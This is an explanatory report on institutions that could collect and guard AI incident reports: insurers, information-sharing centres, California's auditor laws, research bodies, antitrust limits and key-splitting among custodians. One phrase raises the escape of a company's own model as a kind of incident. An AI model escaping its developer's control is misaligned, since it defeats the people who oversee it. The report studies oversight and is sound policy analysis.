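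Insurance could give companies a stronger reason to check one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and have companies review one another's incidents. If the companies had to share the cost of a disaster, each would want to know about the others' mistakes. But they would also share an interest in keeping evidence from people who might sue them.

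### Information-sharing centres

Many American industries run an information sharing and analysis centre, which collects warnings about cyberattacks. A presidential directive encouraged the creation of these centres in 1998, and banks set up one of the first the following year. A bank that detects an attack can send the details to the centre, whose staff remove the bank's name and warn other members. A label on each warning shows who recipients may share it with.

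Members' fees pay for most information-sharing centres, but some have relied on public money. The centre for state and local governments had to start charging its members in 2025, after the federal government ended its funding. The electricity industry's centre belongs to an organisation that also enforces reliability rules, so it keeps members' reports away from the enforcement staff. A body that both received AI incident reports and certified developers would need a similar separation between the two functions.

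The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre could spread warnings quickly, but it would not be independent of the state if it answered to the department. Such centres also work best for attacks by outsiders, which embarrass a company less than the escape of its own model.

### California's two laws on auditors

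An auditor can examine one company in much more depth than an industry group can. Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds for losing it will include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is important because an organisation may hold several developers' secrets.

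The organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report summarising its methods and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, and it doesn't have to report what it found at any company, so legislators may not learn from the report whether a model is dangerous.

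An earlier version of the law would have given developers more legal protection in return for certification. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may carry out these audits. Fees from auditors will fund the registry, which will publish each auditor's qualifications and procedures. The audit report itself goes to the company and must identify any important gaps in the evidence available to the auditor. The auditor must keep the supporting records for ten years.

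The state can investigate an auditor accused of breaking the rules, obtain the information it needs, and remove the auditor from the registry. An auditor's employees may report violations to the Attorney General. But the law does not require an auditor who finds a dangerous model to tell the state. The final version of the law also allows an auditor to take a job with a client as soon as the audit ends, whereas an earlier version required a 12-month wait.

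Developers may need these auditors sooner than legislators expected. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up both laws, and the recommendations he published in November would make independent verification mandatory. At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). California's registry may not open until two years after that.

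An experiment in India shows why it matters who pays an auditor. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

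The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered on its own. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. Still, California could adopt a similar system by charging developers a levy and choosing their auditors. METR and Redwood Research refused payment for their review of the Hugging Face breach, which removed one conflict of interest, but the company could still limit what they examined.

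### Research bodies that receive reports

A university or non-profit could collect incident reports from many companies and study them for patterns. NASA does this for aviation, but it is part of the government. A closer model is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which began in 1988 after a self-copying program, or worm, spread across the early internet. People who find a software flaw can report it to the centre, which contacts the software's maker and normally publishes the flaw 45 days later, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Like Project Zero's deadlines, this deadline gives the centre some power over companies it has no authority to punish.

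A research body could also hear about incidents that developers miss. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't see what other people do with them. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to include organisations that build on or use a model, as well as its original developer.

Federal money pays for most of the Carnegie Mellon centre's work, and being at a university doesn't protect its files from the government. In 2014, researchers at the institute that runs the centre did Defense Department-funded research in which they collected identifying information about users of Tor, software that hides people's locations online. A federal judge confirmed in 2016 that law enforcement had obtained some of that information with a subpoena.

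Legislators could give custodians more protection. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send reports of medical errors to private patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't order anyone to disclose those reports in a lawsuit. The law doesn't protect ordinary medical records, so an injured patient can still get evidence. An AI law could similarly protect what a developer told a custodian without protecting the logs of the incident.

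### How the custodians compare

A court can generally enforce a valid subpoena against any of these bodies, so the table lists only additional powers to obtain their files.

| Custodian | Who pays | Who else can demand its files | Who can remove its leaders | What safety information it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear plant operators | Nobody, though the NRC can demand records from the plants | A board of industry executives | None |
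| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Nobody | Member companies | None |
| Information-sharing centres | Usually members | Usually nobody | Usually members | None |
| Verification organisations under SB 813 | Usually the company being assessed | The state, for documents that support an application | Their own owners or boards, though the state can end the designation | None |
| Registered auditors under AB 1405 | The company being audited | The state, when investigating a violation | Their own owners or boards, though the state can remove them from the registry | None |
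| CERT Coordination Center | Mainly the federal government | Its sponsors, under their contracts | Carnegie Mellon University | Software flaws, normally after 45 days, under its own policy |

Only the last of these custodians regularly publishes what it learns, and it could change that policy. The others could know about a danger for years without having to warn the public.

### Antitrust limits on sharing

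American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A company that tells its rivals about a software flaw is unlikely to break this law, but companies that agree to delay their next models might.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They claimed that the companies' leaders had illegally coordinated by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

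Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since the leaders could have reached the same opinion independently. But if the companies did agree to slow down, safety might not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

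A custodian can be liable too. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes safety codes for boilers. In the 1970s, society officials with ties to one manufacturer arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that a smaller rival's safety device violated the code. The manufacturer's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body run by three leading developers could face a similar claim if it called a competitor's model unsafe.

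A custodian can reduce the risk by collecting reports from each company separately and passing on only what the others need to address a danger. Rivals would learn about a new way to steal model weights but not about one another's release dates or computing power. The 2015 cybersecurity law, while it remains in force, protects the part of this sharing that concerns cyberattacks.

Government guidance could also help companies decide what to share, though it wouldn't stop customers from suing. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*.

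### Whether custodians would answer to industry

The companies being watched fund most of these bodies and run several of them. Newsom has said that leaving AI regulation to the companies allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". Auditors also have commercial interests. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored an early version of SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies the bill would create, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*.

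The same few experts may also work for both a standards authority and the organisations that scrutinise its members. Li reports that the companies planning the new standards authority considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, although they had not formally approached everyone on their list. If Barnes took the post, METR might find it harder to criticise the authority's members.

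Supporters of private oversight reply that a government regulator has its own conflicts of interest. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Companies could also split the information among several custodians, so that no single one could misuse or bury it.

There are two ways to do this. A company could give each holder a full copy, or it could encrypt the file and divide the key so that, for example, any two of three holders could open it together but none could alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in this way in 1979. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given holder would leak or misuse a file, and a separate 10% chance that it would ignore a serious danger or refuse to help open the file. If the holders act independently,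 the risks are:

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak or misuse | Chance that nobody acts on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Three holders, each with a full copy | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three holders, any two of whom can open the file | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Full copies make it very unlikely that anyone could bury a report, but they give a spy more places to steal it from. They suit a plain account of an incident, which would do little harm if it leaked. A divided key is better for test transcripts that could help someone make a weapon, but worse for an urgent warning, because officials might have to wait for a second holder to agree.

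These figures depend on the holders being independent. Three auditors who all rely on OpenAI for their income might ignore the same problem, and a government could subpoena or threaten three American organisations as easily as one. A state agency, an auditor paid from a levy, and a university in another country would be harder to influence all at once.
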